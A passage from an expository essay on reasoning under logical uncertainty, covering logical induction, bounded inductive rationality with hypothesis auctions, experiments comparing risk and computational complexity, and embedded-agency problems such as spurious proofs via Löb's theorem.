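With many sentences, the order for one share may depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist if the orders change continuously with the prices. At those prices the firm makes no trades, except possibly buying shares at $1 or selling them at $0, neither of which can make money. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would have no balancing price, so the theory allows only continuous trading rules. The balancing prices may not be exact fractions, so the firm can still gain up to 2^(−n) dollars on day n.

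Over all days, the firm gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. But if any trader on the list could exploit the market, a copy of that trader with a large enough budget would gain without limit. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that gain and could lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would gain without limit too. Since the firm's gains are bounded, no efficient trader exploits these prices.

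A trader need not have a view about whether a sentence is true. In many methods for combining experts, by contrast, each expert predicts the outcome, and experts who have predicted well get more weight. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45, a trader can buy the first and sell the second without knowing what either means. Each trader can therefore correct one kind of inconsistency, and the prices reflect all of these corrections.

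### What the prices come to reflect

The criterion mentions only profits, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from it. One concerns provable sentences. Suppose that φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all theorems, and that a program can write them down efficiently, though proving them may take far longer. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the credence on day n in the nth sentence. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

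For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input still proves the claim for that input, but if input n takes 2ⁿ days, the proof for input 50 will take about three trillion years. But the pattern is easy to state, and for large enough n, a logical inductor's credence that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2 will be close to 1 by day n. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share in one of these claims for less than 95 cents, hold it until the proof arrived, and make a profit of at least 5 cents.

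The credences for outputs 0, 1 and 2 must also eventually add up to nearly 1, even while nobody can tell which output is right. The same goes for the ten possible values of a digit. Hacking's addition axiom requires anyone who knows that exactly one digit is correct to meet this condition from the start. A logical inductor may violate it for a while, but can't keep violating it by any fixed margin on an efficiently generated series of problems.

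Unlike Hacking's axioms and Garber's, logical induction picks out a particular credence for digits that are hard to predict. Consider the statements "the digit of π in position a(n) is 7", where a(n) grows so fast that nobody can compute the digit by day n. The statements are pseudorandom with frequency 1/10 if about one in ten is true, and if the proportion stays the same in any infinite selection that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's own prices. For any series of sentences that is pseudorandom with frequency p, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

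Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

So if these digits of π are this hard to predict, the credence that the digit is 7 approaches 1/10. If the price kept returning to 8 cents, a trader could buy whenever it did and gain an average of 2 cents a share. To keep its risk bounded, the trader would have to wait for earlier statements to be settled before buying many more shares. Someone who, on a hunch, kept giving one digit in each new position a credence of 0.6 would lose to a trader who sold at 60 cents.

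Good credences can look badly calibrated for long stretches. Suppose that statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and that each block has its own remote digit. If the digit is even, every statement in the block is true, and if it is odd, every statement is false. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each statement a credence of 1/2. But during a block of a billion true statements, these credences will look much too low, and a block of ten billion false ones may then make them look much too high. Garrabrant's group handles such cases with a stronger theorem, which applies only to selections of statements spread out enough for the reasoner to learn the earlier answers in between. In these selections, the frequency of true statements is 1/2, which matches the credence.

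### No schedule for learning

All of these guarantees are about what happens eventually, so they don't ensure that a logical inductor's credences are reliable on any particular day. If we set all of a logical inductor's credences to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day.

We also can't calculate in general how long a provable sentence's price will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. An unprovable sentence's price settles below $1, so for some small margin it would fall outside the margin on some later day. Searching for either a proof or such a day would then tell us whether any given sentence is provable, but Church and Turing showed that no program can do this for every sentence.

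Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use, and describe its running time as "abysmal." It searches for prices by brute force, against a mixture of traders that grows every day. It also can't concentrate on the question at hand, so an agent that needs a digit of √2 can't make it spend less time on prime numbers. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't provided a theory of how to reason efficiently about whatever matters to a decision, a demand they trace to Savage's 1967 article. They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting sequences of observations, which has influenced practical methods even though no computer can run it.

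### From credences to choices

A logical inductor has credences but makes no decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that giving those credences to an agent that maximises expected utility leads to difficulties over what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Their theory instead applies the idea of learning from a long series directly to choices, and uses only the rewards of options the agent actually takes.

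In each round, the agent chooses from a set of options and estimates the reward it will get, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that also recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory covers all hypotheses that run within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is its reward, then

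(1/T) × Σ (eₜ − rₜ), summed over the first T rounds,

must not stay above zero by any fixed amount as T grows. This condition puts no restriction on choices by itself. An agent that always bets on a binary digit of π, and estimates 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, would satisfy it if half the digits are 1s.

The second condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this in infinitely many rounds, the agent has to keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short overall of what it promised. Specifically, the running total of reward minus promise across the tests has to fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

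The theory needs promises because an agent that just followed whichever policy had earned the most so far could be misled if it had tested the policies under different conditions. Suppose the options in each round are sums of money. Always taking the largest sum could look worse than a foolish policy if the agent happened to test it mostly in rounds where every sum was small. Comparing each reward with a promise made for that particular round removes this bias.

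### An auction among hypotheses

To show that a program can meet both conditions, Oesterheld and colleagues have the hypotheses compete in an auction. Each hypothesis receives a small allowance every round and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner then pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

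Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to an unlimited amount over time, so that it always gets another chance, but the average amount given out per round must shrink to zero. For example, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(t × i²) in round t. The paper shows that the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total of all the allowances if all balances start at zero. With this formula, the limit after 1,000 rounds is about 12.3, or 0.012 per round, and the per-round limit keeps falling as more rounds are played.

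The second condition holds because a hypothesis can promise more than the winning bid only when it can't afford to bid what it promises. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, the hypothesis must have lost its unlimited allowance by winning auctions and earning less than it paid.

Now suppose that in round t the agent can take either 42 cents or a bet that pays $1 if binary digit number 2ᵗ of π, counting from the point, is 1, and nothing if it is 0. We can follow three hypotheses:

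- "Bold" recommends the bet and promises 90 cents.
- "Modest" recommends the bet and promises 48 cents.
- "Safe" recommends the 42 cents and promises exactly that.

Each starts with $1 and receives an allowance of 10 cents after every round. (These sums are generous, to keep the example short, and the allowances would later have to shrink.) The bids and rewards are in cents:

| Round | Digit | Bold bids | Modest bids | Safe bids | Agent takes | Reward |
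|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 48 | 42 | the bet | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 48 | 42 | the bet | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 30 | 48 | 42 | the bet | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 34 | 42 | 42 cents | 42 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 44 | 42 | the bet | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 48 | 42 | the bet | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 48 | 42 | the bet | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 30 | 48 | 42 | the bet | 100 |

Bold wins the first auction, pays 90 cents for nothing and can then bid only 20. Modest then loses money twice through bad luck and no longer has enough to back its promise, so in round 4 the agent takes the 42 cents. Without allowances, the agent would take the 42 cents in every later round, giving up a good bet permanently because of three unlucky digits. With allowances, Bold saves enough to try again in round 5 and fails again. Modest returns in round 6 and has $1.40 by the end of round 8.

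In these eight rounds, the agent's estimates total $4.22 and its rewards total $2.42. It overestimated by $1.80, which came out of the $5.40 of starting money and allowances.

### Why a bet comes to be worth its average

If half the digits are 1s and nobody can predict them efficiently, Modest earns an average of 50 cents each time it pays 48. Its balance tends to grow, so eventually it can always afford its bid. The same is true of a hypothesis that promises 49 cents, or 49.9. Bold loses money on average whenever it pays more than 50 cents, so its allowance pays for only occasional attempts. The agent's estimate therefore can't stay any fixed amount below 50 cents. Since the agent must not overestimate either, it has to earn at least 50 cents a round on average, which it can't do by taking the 42 cents.

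If the certain sum changes from round to round, Safe always promises exactly what it delivers, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least the larger of 50 cents and the certain sum, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The agent can earn that much only by taking the bet when the certain sum is below 50 cents and taking the certain sum when it is above, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

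Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of this. Suppose that each round t includes an option whose payoff is an independent random draw with mean μₜ, and that hypotheses can efficiently identify the option and compute the mean. Then, with probability 1, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of the μₜ. If every option is of this kind, the agent comes to choose the one with the highest expected reward.

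The digits of π are not random, so the proof requires only that payoffs based on them be unpredictable. The payoffs count as random with means μₜ if no efficient rule for selecting rounds in advance picks out a series whose average payoff differs from the average of the means. The proof considers a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises a payoff of, say, μₜ − 0.01. If the agent rejected this hypothesis infinitely often, it would have to test it infinitely often. But the agent is an efficient program, so the rounds it selects for testing can't have payoffs that average less than their means. Payoffs in those tests would exceed the promised amounts by an average of 0.01, and the agent would have no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

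Savage derived expected utility from the consistency of a person's preferences, but here it comes from the agent's experience, and the agent may never have multiplied a credence by a utility. The result depends on the assumption that guessing the nth digit of π better than chance takes on the order of n steps, and Oesterheld's group knows of no proof of this. If someone found a faster method, a hypothesis could use it to promise $1 for the right bets, and the agent would learn to follow that hypothesis instead.

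They also prove that an agent will not steadily lose money to anyone who offers it bad bets if it secures a guaranteed sum whenever an efficient hypothesis can identify one. They then apply the theory to agents that play games against each other.

### The price of waiting for the long run

A boundedly rational inductive agent can't run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it considers. If it could, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never test that hypothesis and so would violate the second condition. But the agent needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. The extra factor must grow without limit, but it can grow as slowly as we like because the agent can add new hypotheses to the auction very gradually.

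This bound is much better than any that Garrabrant's group gives for its market, but it is less practical than it sounds. An agent that adds hypotheses slowly may make an enormous number of poor decisions before it tries a useful one. If it adds them quickly, it has to run all of them in every round.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tries to make logical induction practical by training language models against a limited set of traders. The training objective is based on logical induction's idea of credences that bounded traders can't exploit. Earlier researchers had computed Dutch books against language models, but only to measure how inconsistent the models were. Here the trader can also learn, and the model trains against it. Finite training against chosen traders can't provide the guarantees of the original theory, which cover every efficient trader over unlimited time, but it could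 still remove inconsistencies that simple traders can find. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the logical induction criterion as one answer to the question of how to assign credences while proofs are still being found.

Neither of the two main theories subtracts the cost of thinking. Like other fixed limits on computation, their time limits ignore the stakes.

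### One box or many

If an experimenter offers a long series of boxes like Lipman's, each depending on a different remote digit, a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to do as well as the best program in Russell and Subramanian's theory. (We can divide the sums by $200 to keep the rewards between 0 and 1.) If no hypothesis can compute the digits in time and one box in ten is empty, the agent comes to value a box at $180 and chooses accordingly. If some hypothesis can compute each digit in time, it can recommend the box when it is full and the cash when it is empty, and promise exactly the right amount. Since its promises are always accurate, the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely often.

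Russell and Subramanian's designer had to know beforehand how many boxes were empty, while this agent finds out by opening them.

Lipman's experimenter offers only one box, and the theory makes no recommendation about a single choice. An agent could take the $100, take the box, or accept a single cent if that were also offered, and still satisfy both conditions over the rest of its life. A logical inductor may likewise give any credence to an empty box on the day of the choice. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation, saying that neither their theory nor any other could determine the odds at which to bet with a colleague on an unproved conjecture.

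The person in front of the blackboard may have seen many digits of irrational numbers and noticed that each value appears about a tenth of the time. If she treats the 10,000th digit of √2 as another of these, she has a reason, which Hacking's axioms don't provide, to give each value a credence of 1/10. But both theories allow her to get this particular digit wrong, as long as she doesn't keep making the same mistake.

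## Whether an unfinished calculation is like an unseen coin

Suppose there is a second box next to Lipman's. The experimenter has already rolled a ten-sided die under a cup, and the box is empty if the die shows 1 and holds $200 otherwise. A woman who gives each possible digit and each face of the die a credence of 1/10 values each box at $180. Hacking would approve, because he thought a theory of choice need not distinguish proof from observation. Radner thought that Savage's theory worked for the die, but that not knowing the implications of what one knows was a different kind of problem. The question is whether she has any reason to treat the digit differently from the die.

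### What sets the digit apart

The die has already landed, so its result is as settled as the digit, unlike that of a coin nobody has tossed yet. The difference is that the definition on the blackboard determines the digit, so the wrong digits contradict something she knows, while the wrong faces of the die do not. Savage's theory therefore excludes the wrong digits. If we admit them as possibilities, as Hacking did, she can calculate expected values for either box in the usual way.

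She could also find the digit by working long enough, whereas she can't learn how the die landed just by thinking. We can remove most of this difference by letting her pay to lift the cup. If lifting it costs $5 and computing the digit costs $5, she faces the same problem with both boxes, and with $100 as the alternative it is worth paying in both cases. The comparison is less exact if she knows no method for computing the digit, because she can't tell what the answer would cost. And if no algorithm can settle a question, she is like someone pulling at a cup that may be glued to the table. She can still have credences about whether it will come off, but she has little to base them on.

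Another difference concerns whoever offers her a bet. She can watch the cup to make sure that nobody looks under it, but she can't stop a bookmaker from computing the digit at home. Suppose he offers her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $10 if the digit is 3. By her own credence it is worth $1. But she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that he has computed the digit, in which case he would offer the ticket only if it loses. If the digit is 3, the chance that he makes the offer is therefore 1/2, and otherwise he is sure to make it. Once he has made it, her credence in 3 should be

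(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053

The ticket is worth only about 53 cents, so she should refuse it. This is ordinary probabilistic reasoning, which insurers also use when customers know more than they do about their own health. If the bet is on whether the digit is odd or even, and the bookmaker has to offer both sides on the same terms, she can remove his advantage by tossing a coin to choose a side. She then wins with probability 1/2 whatever the digit is, even if the bookmaker knows it.

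Errors in calculation also tend to occur together. Suppose she computes 100 digits with a program that she is 90% sure is correct, and that a faulty program would do no better than guessing. She should expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 correct digits. If each digit independently had a 91% chance of being correct, she would almost never get fewer than 80 right. But because all the digits come from the same program, there is a 10% chance that she gets only about 10 right, which matters a great deal if she has bet her savings on getting at least 80.

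Dice can behave like this too, if they all come from a factory that may have loaded them. She can handle either case by assigning credences to combinations of results as well as to single results. The mathematical case is harder because she may not know which problems are related. Two conjectures that look unconnected may turn out to be equivalent, and she would have to discover that mathematical fact too.

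So ordinary probability can represent all these differences if it allows inconsistent states. But it is less useful to her for the digit than for the die, because she may not know how much work the calculation takes or which of her errors are correlated.

### Sampling and searching

In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2019) go further and argue that probability is a poor way to represent uncertainty that comes from the difficulty of a calculation. They compare two tasks in which a person must choose three of ten securities, each of which will be worth either $1 or nothing.

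In one task, chance determines which securities pay, and the person sees 30 signals about each. Each signal is right 70% of the time, so a favourable one multiplies the odds that the security pays by 7/3, and an unfavourable one divides them by 7/3. A security that pays typically produces 21 favourable signals and 9 unfavourable ones, which turns even odds into odds of about 26,000 to 1.

The other task is a knapsack problem. The person knows the values and weights of ten items and wants the most valuable collection that weighs no more than 265. Each security corresponds to an item and pays $1 if that item belongs to the best collection. The person repeatedly fills the knapsack at random, each time moving her credences towards the items in the best collection she has found so far. After 30 attempts, her credences still swing up and down and don't show which securities will pay.

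There are only 82 ways to fill this knapsack, so she could simply check them all. If she keeps drawing at random, with a 1/82 chance of finding the best collection each time, she needs about 245 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. (Bossaerts and colleagues give a figure of about 400, which doesn't follow from their own 1/82.)

This is a good argument against random sampling, but a much weaker one against probability. Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/82 in each collection being the best. Whenever she checks a new one, she can compare it with the best so far, reduce her credence in the worse of the two to 0 and raise the others in proportion. This is ordinary conditionalization on what is possible for her, and it gives her the answer after 82 checks. Bossaerts and colleagues instead use a running average. They concede that it may not look like Bayes' theorem, but reply that Savage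 lets people start with any credences they like. That freedom doesn't extend to how people change their credences afterwards.

Sampling works well for some mathematical questions and poorly for some empirical ones, so its effectiveness doesn't separate the two kinds either. Dropping needles is a reasonable way to estimate the mathematical constant 2/π. But someone who has left her passport in one of 82 drawers would be foolish to open drawers at random without remembering which ones she had tried.

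Bossaerts and colleagues also describe an experiment on how people solve such problems. Participants had five minutes to fill a knapsack from 10 to 12 items, and they earned more the closer they came to the best solution. A computer added up the values and weights for them. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how badly a greedy algorithm does on it. This algorithm takes items in order of value per unit of weight until no more will fit. In the ten-item example above, it picks five items worth 322 in total and just misses a sixth, which is one unit too heavy. The best collection is three items worth 375.

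A problem has difficulty 0 if the greedy algorithm solves it, and difficulty 4 if someone must first choose four of the items correctly. About 77% of participants solved problems of difficulty 0, but only about 7% solved those of difficulty 4, although they put more effort into the harder ones. Participants did far better than random sampling would have. Their first choices resembled the greedy algorithm, and many of them later searched more systematically.

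This is decent evidence that people search for an answer instead of sampling, and that they often fail even when they have all the information. But the participants didn't report credences or bet on anything random, so we can't tell whether they would have treated the two kinds of uncertainty alike.

### Lotteries and mirrors

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, compared the two more directly. He showed people 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and measured how much money they considered as valuable as a payout from the boxes. In the lottery version, the payout was the contents of one box opened at random. In the version he called a "mirror", it was the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. The mirror involves no chance, so anyone unsure of its value is unsure only about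 what follows from the information they were given.

People tend to value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50. The pattern reverses for losses. People also tend to reject gambles that mix a loss with a somewhat larger gain, which economists call loss aversion. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains these patterns by how people weigh probabilities and losses.

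In Oprea's main experiment, 184 online participants valued 12 lotteries and the 12 corresponding mirrors. The pattern for small and large chances was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one version tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Making the arithmetic easier by using 4 boxes instead of 100 had little effect. Among 113 students playing for five times the stakes, the pattern for small and large chances was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

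Oprea concluded that people find lotteries and their riskless "mirrors" hard to value and use rough shortcuts for both. On this view, much of what looks like an attitude to risk is error. Hacking had argued that a person may treat an unfinished sum like a chance. If Oprea is right, people also value lotteries with the shortcuts they use for sums they haven't finished.

One possible mechanism is what Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) call cognitive uncertainty, a person's doubt about whether her own choice was the best one. According to Oprea, they made problems harder, measured this doubt directly, and found that it helps explain distorted reactions to probabilities, errors in forecasts and failures to update on evidence. Someone who doubts her calculation may move her answer towards a default. If the default is the middle of the scale, she will overvalue small chances and undervalue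 large ones. Oprea also asked his participants to estimate the chance that they had chosen badly, and those with more doubt showed stronger patterns in both lotteries and mirrors.

### Confusion or calculation?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that his participants were mostly confused. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery before valuing the lotteries, and four about its mirror before valuing the mirrors. At least one mistake was made by 75% of participants. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid, and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Across the whole sample, 21% of participants valued a clearly worse option above a better one, such as 10 boxes of $25 above 90 boxes of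 $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

Careless answers can produce the same patterns that Oprea found. Suppose that a fifth of participants choose at random between $0 and $25, and everyone else correctly values the mirror with ten full boxes at $2.50. The average is 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. Suppose instead that everyone doubts her arithmetic and moves a fifth of the way from $2.50 to $12.50, the middle of the scale. Everyone then answers $4.50, so the average is the same, but the median is $4.50 instead of $2.50.

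Much of the dispute came to be about whether to use averages or medians. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, pointed out that even among participants who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts. About 75% of all deviations went that way, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained similarly strong. He also argued that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each mistake before continuing. The share making mistakes about the mirror fell by more than half from the first question to the last.

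The point about training is persuasive and suggests that one early mistake is a poor reason to discard a participant. The other evidence is less decisive. In the eight tasks where the boxes held a single prize or loss with a chance of 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%, answers spread evenly over the scale would deviate in the direction of prospect theory about 83% of the time, so a figure of 75% can't rule out random answers. The correlation can't either, because a person who answers carelessly about lotteries will probably answer carelessly about mirrors. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a revised version of the critique that makes this argument. Oprea counts hasty and inattentive answers among the shortcuts people use when a valuation is hard, so the two sides disagree partly about what to call the same behaviour.

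A second critique, announced in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, attributes Oprea's results to how values were elicited. It reports that 55% of subjects put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10, and that the others valued mirrors much closer to what the mirrors paid.

A simple choice between two options avoids some of these problems, because random answers pull the results towards an even split. But experiments in this format have not settled the matter. According to Simonsohn, Wu found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

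### People who distrust their own arithmetic

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a series of experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. In the main experiment, 999 participants each made 20 choices. A risky choice might be between a guaranteed sum and a bag of tickets, some worth $30 and the rest worth nothing. In the risk-free version, every ticket paid the same amount, but the participant had to calculate it from a formula such as 0.8 × $30.

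At first, people seemed to avoid the formulas somewhat as they avoided the risky bags. When they had to write down what each ticket paid before choosing, they avoided the formulas much less but remained cautious about real risks. In a further experiment, 300 people saw a red notice next to each risk-free choice saying that it involved no risk. Overall, Bernheim and colleagues found little similarity between the two kinds of choice once people understood which was which, and concluded that most of the similarity came from people who mistook a sum for a gamble.

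They also found limited support for an explanation closer to the problem of the digit. Some people may understand that the formula involves no risk but doubt their own answer, and so prefer the option that requires no calculation. They would be treating their own arithmetic much as they would treat an unseen coin. Participants generally calculated accurately but still penalised the options that required calculation.

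People's reports of their confidence suggest that the two kinds of doubt feel different. Bernheim and colleagues asked people who were less than fully confident in a choice to rate possible reasons. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons implying that the choice itself could have been better, such as not fully understanding the options or using a rough shortcut, came top for 52% of the risk-free choices but only 22% of the risky ones. This makes it a problem to use low confidence as a measure of cognitive uncertainty, because a person may lack confidence in a bet she understands perfectly. A follow-up with 349 people, which used a more precise question from Enke's own research, gave broadly similar results.

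### What an experiment could settle

These experiments show how people choose, but not how the woman with the two boxes ought to choose. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and goals, but perfect ability to optimise, would choose differently. Any bet on a wrong digit is therefore improvable, since the planner would know the right one. They don't call every improvable choice a mistake, because a shortcut may be the best option for someone who has to do the thinking herself. Savage's standard of logical omniscience resembles the planner's, while Good's Type II rationality takes the effort of thinking into account. Even if everyone in an experiment priced the digit below the die, we would still need an argument about which standard to apply.

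An experiment could help explain why people treat the two differently, if they do, by replacing mirrors with bets on digits. These bets pay all or nothing, as lotteries do, so nobody would have to understand an averaging rule.

Suppose we offer someone a choice between $10 if a remote digit of √2 is odd and $10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. We vary the number of red balls to find the number at which she switches bets. We then do the same for an even digit, and for odd and even results on a die she has covered herself. If she treats the digit and the die alike, her two switching points should add up to 100 in both cases. If they add up to 100 for the die but only 90 for the digit, she is avoiding the digit. Her credences can't explain this, since those in odd and even must add up to 1. Random answers can't explain it either, because they would affect the digit bets and the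 die bets in the same way.

She may be avoiding the digit because she suspects that the experimenter has computed it. To check this, we can let her toss a coin to choose between odd and even after the experimenter has fixed the terms. If the gap disappears, she was worried about what he knew. We can also replace the remote digit with one that she has just worked out by hand. If the gap grows and she still avoids the bet when a coin chooses her side, she is not avoiding it because she distrusts her arithmetic, since the coin gives her an even chance whether or not her answer is right. If she avoids betting on her answer but is happy to let the coin choose, she probably distrusts her arithmetic, and we can compare her switching points with how often her answers are correct.

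## When the uncertain fact is the agent's own choice

The woman with the two boxes may not know how the die landed or what the digit is, but neither depends on what she decides. Savage's theory assumes this independence, because it allows any act to be paired with any state. But suppose the agent is a computer program. Its output follows from its code, just as a digit of √2 follows from the definition of a square root. If the agent knows its own code, its choice is one of the mathematical facts that follow from what it knows.

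This is a problem for Savage's notion of a state. If a state fully describes the relevant part of the world, including the program, and the program will in fact take the cash, then it takes the cash in every consistent state. The act of taking the box would have to assign consequences to states in which the program takes the cash. We can avoid this by leaving the program out of the states, which works as long as nothing else in the world depends on its choice, but fails if somebody else can run the same code.

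An omniscient agent also has trouble comparing its options. A common way to work out what an option B is worth is to use credences conditional on taking it. If the agent is already certain that it won't take B, then P(B) = 0, and

P(good result | B) = P(good result and B) / P(B) = 0/0

which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that standard Bayesian agents can hardly avoid this. They are logically omniscient, so one that knows its own code also knows its own action.

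In another example, assuming omniscience leads to a contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a program that can take either 50 cents or a box. The box holds $1 if the program takes the 50 cents, and nothing if the program takes the box. Suppose the program is omniscient and always takes the option worth more. If it is going to take the 50 cents, it knows that the box holds $1, so it takes the box instead. If it is going to take the box, it knows that the box is empty, so it takes the 50 cents. Such a program therefore cannot exist. The boundedly rational inductive agents that learn from hypotheses and their promises learn to take the 50 cents in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, because a hypothesis that recommends the 50 cents and promises exactly 50 cents always keeps its promise.

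### Taking $5 over $10

Suppose a program A can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and that of its surroundings, which pay it whatever it takes. Demski and Garrabrant consider a version of A that works like this:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A takes the $5, it gets x dollars, and if A takes the $10, it gets y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
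2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

We would expect the search to fail and A to take the $10. But consider this sentence, G: "If A takes the $5, it gets $5, and if A takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose G has a proof. If A searches for long enough, it finds the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. A then gets $5, so the first half of G is true.
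3. A doesn't take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. Every sentence that begins "if A takes the $10" is therefore true, including the second half of G.
4. So if G has a proof, G is true. This argument uses only the code, so A's axioms can prove the sentence "if G has a proof, then G".
5. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if the axioms can prove "if G has a proof, then G", they can also prove G. So G has a proof.
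6. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

By Löb's theorem, axioms of this kind can prove "if G has a proof, then G" only when they can also prove G. So they can't prove in general that whatever they prove is true. This is surprising because such a sentence sounds harmless whatever G is.

Searching longer doesn't help A, because the argument works only if A searches for long enough. A program that stopped searching early would take the $10.

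Every step of the proof is valid, and G is true. The mistake is using G to compare the options. Its second half is true only because A doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what taking the $10 would have brought. When people say "if I took the $10, I would be richer", they don't mean the logician's "if". Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and describes an agent that checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious helper can make this agent choose badly by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

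An outsider can easily evaluate this choice by imagining one program that takes the $5 and another that takes the $10, then comparing what they get. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the outsider has already resolved most of the difficulty by separating the agent from the rest of the world, so that one program can be swapped for another. The program can't observe that separation from the inside. A person who knows that she will take the $10 may also have strange beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. That belief is harmless because it still favours taking the $10.

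### Stopping the spurious proof

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) writes out a similar argument line by line and marks the steps that can fail. The agent considers each option separately, checks the possible payoffs in some order and keeps the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take the $10, it can prove that taking the $10 would bring any payoff at all, so it keeps whichever payoff it checks first. Suppose it checks $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 would then make it take the $5, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The argument depends on the agent knowing its search order, because otherwise it can't get from "a proof exists" to "I will find that proof first".

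Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some option. If it finds one, it immediately takes that option. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, so if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists. The agent can then prove only the correct payoffs, and it takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen shows that checking the highest possible payoff first has the same effect, and that in his model no other search order guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are.

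The rule works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do, which Benson-Tilsen finds unsatisfactory. An agent that could rewrite its own code might not keep the rule. His model also gives the agent an oracle that correctly reports whether any given statement has a proof, which no program can do. If the agent uses credences instead of proofs, taking any option with a credence of 0 may raise that credence only to an infinitely small value.

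Ordinary doubt, such as a program's doubt that its hardware works, may not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still have the problem within that 95%. Doubt can also produce bad comparisons. Suppose an agent always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to come with all the other effects of the damage, so it keeps going left for a bad reason.

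Another approach is to make the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It will then learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. But an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing, but may hire one that only steals occasionally at random, because the interviewer can't foresee such a theft or dismisses it as a fluke. The agent would therefore wrongly conclude from its random trials that it could have a policy of stealing and still get the job.

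### What would follow from a falsehood?

Lipman avoided asking what an agent would prefer after learning a contradiction. A program that knows its own code can't avoid such questions, because all of its options except one are mathematically impossible. To compare its options, it needs to work out what would "really" follow if it took one that it does not take.

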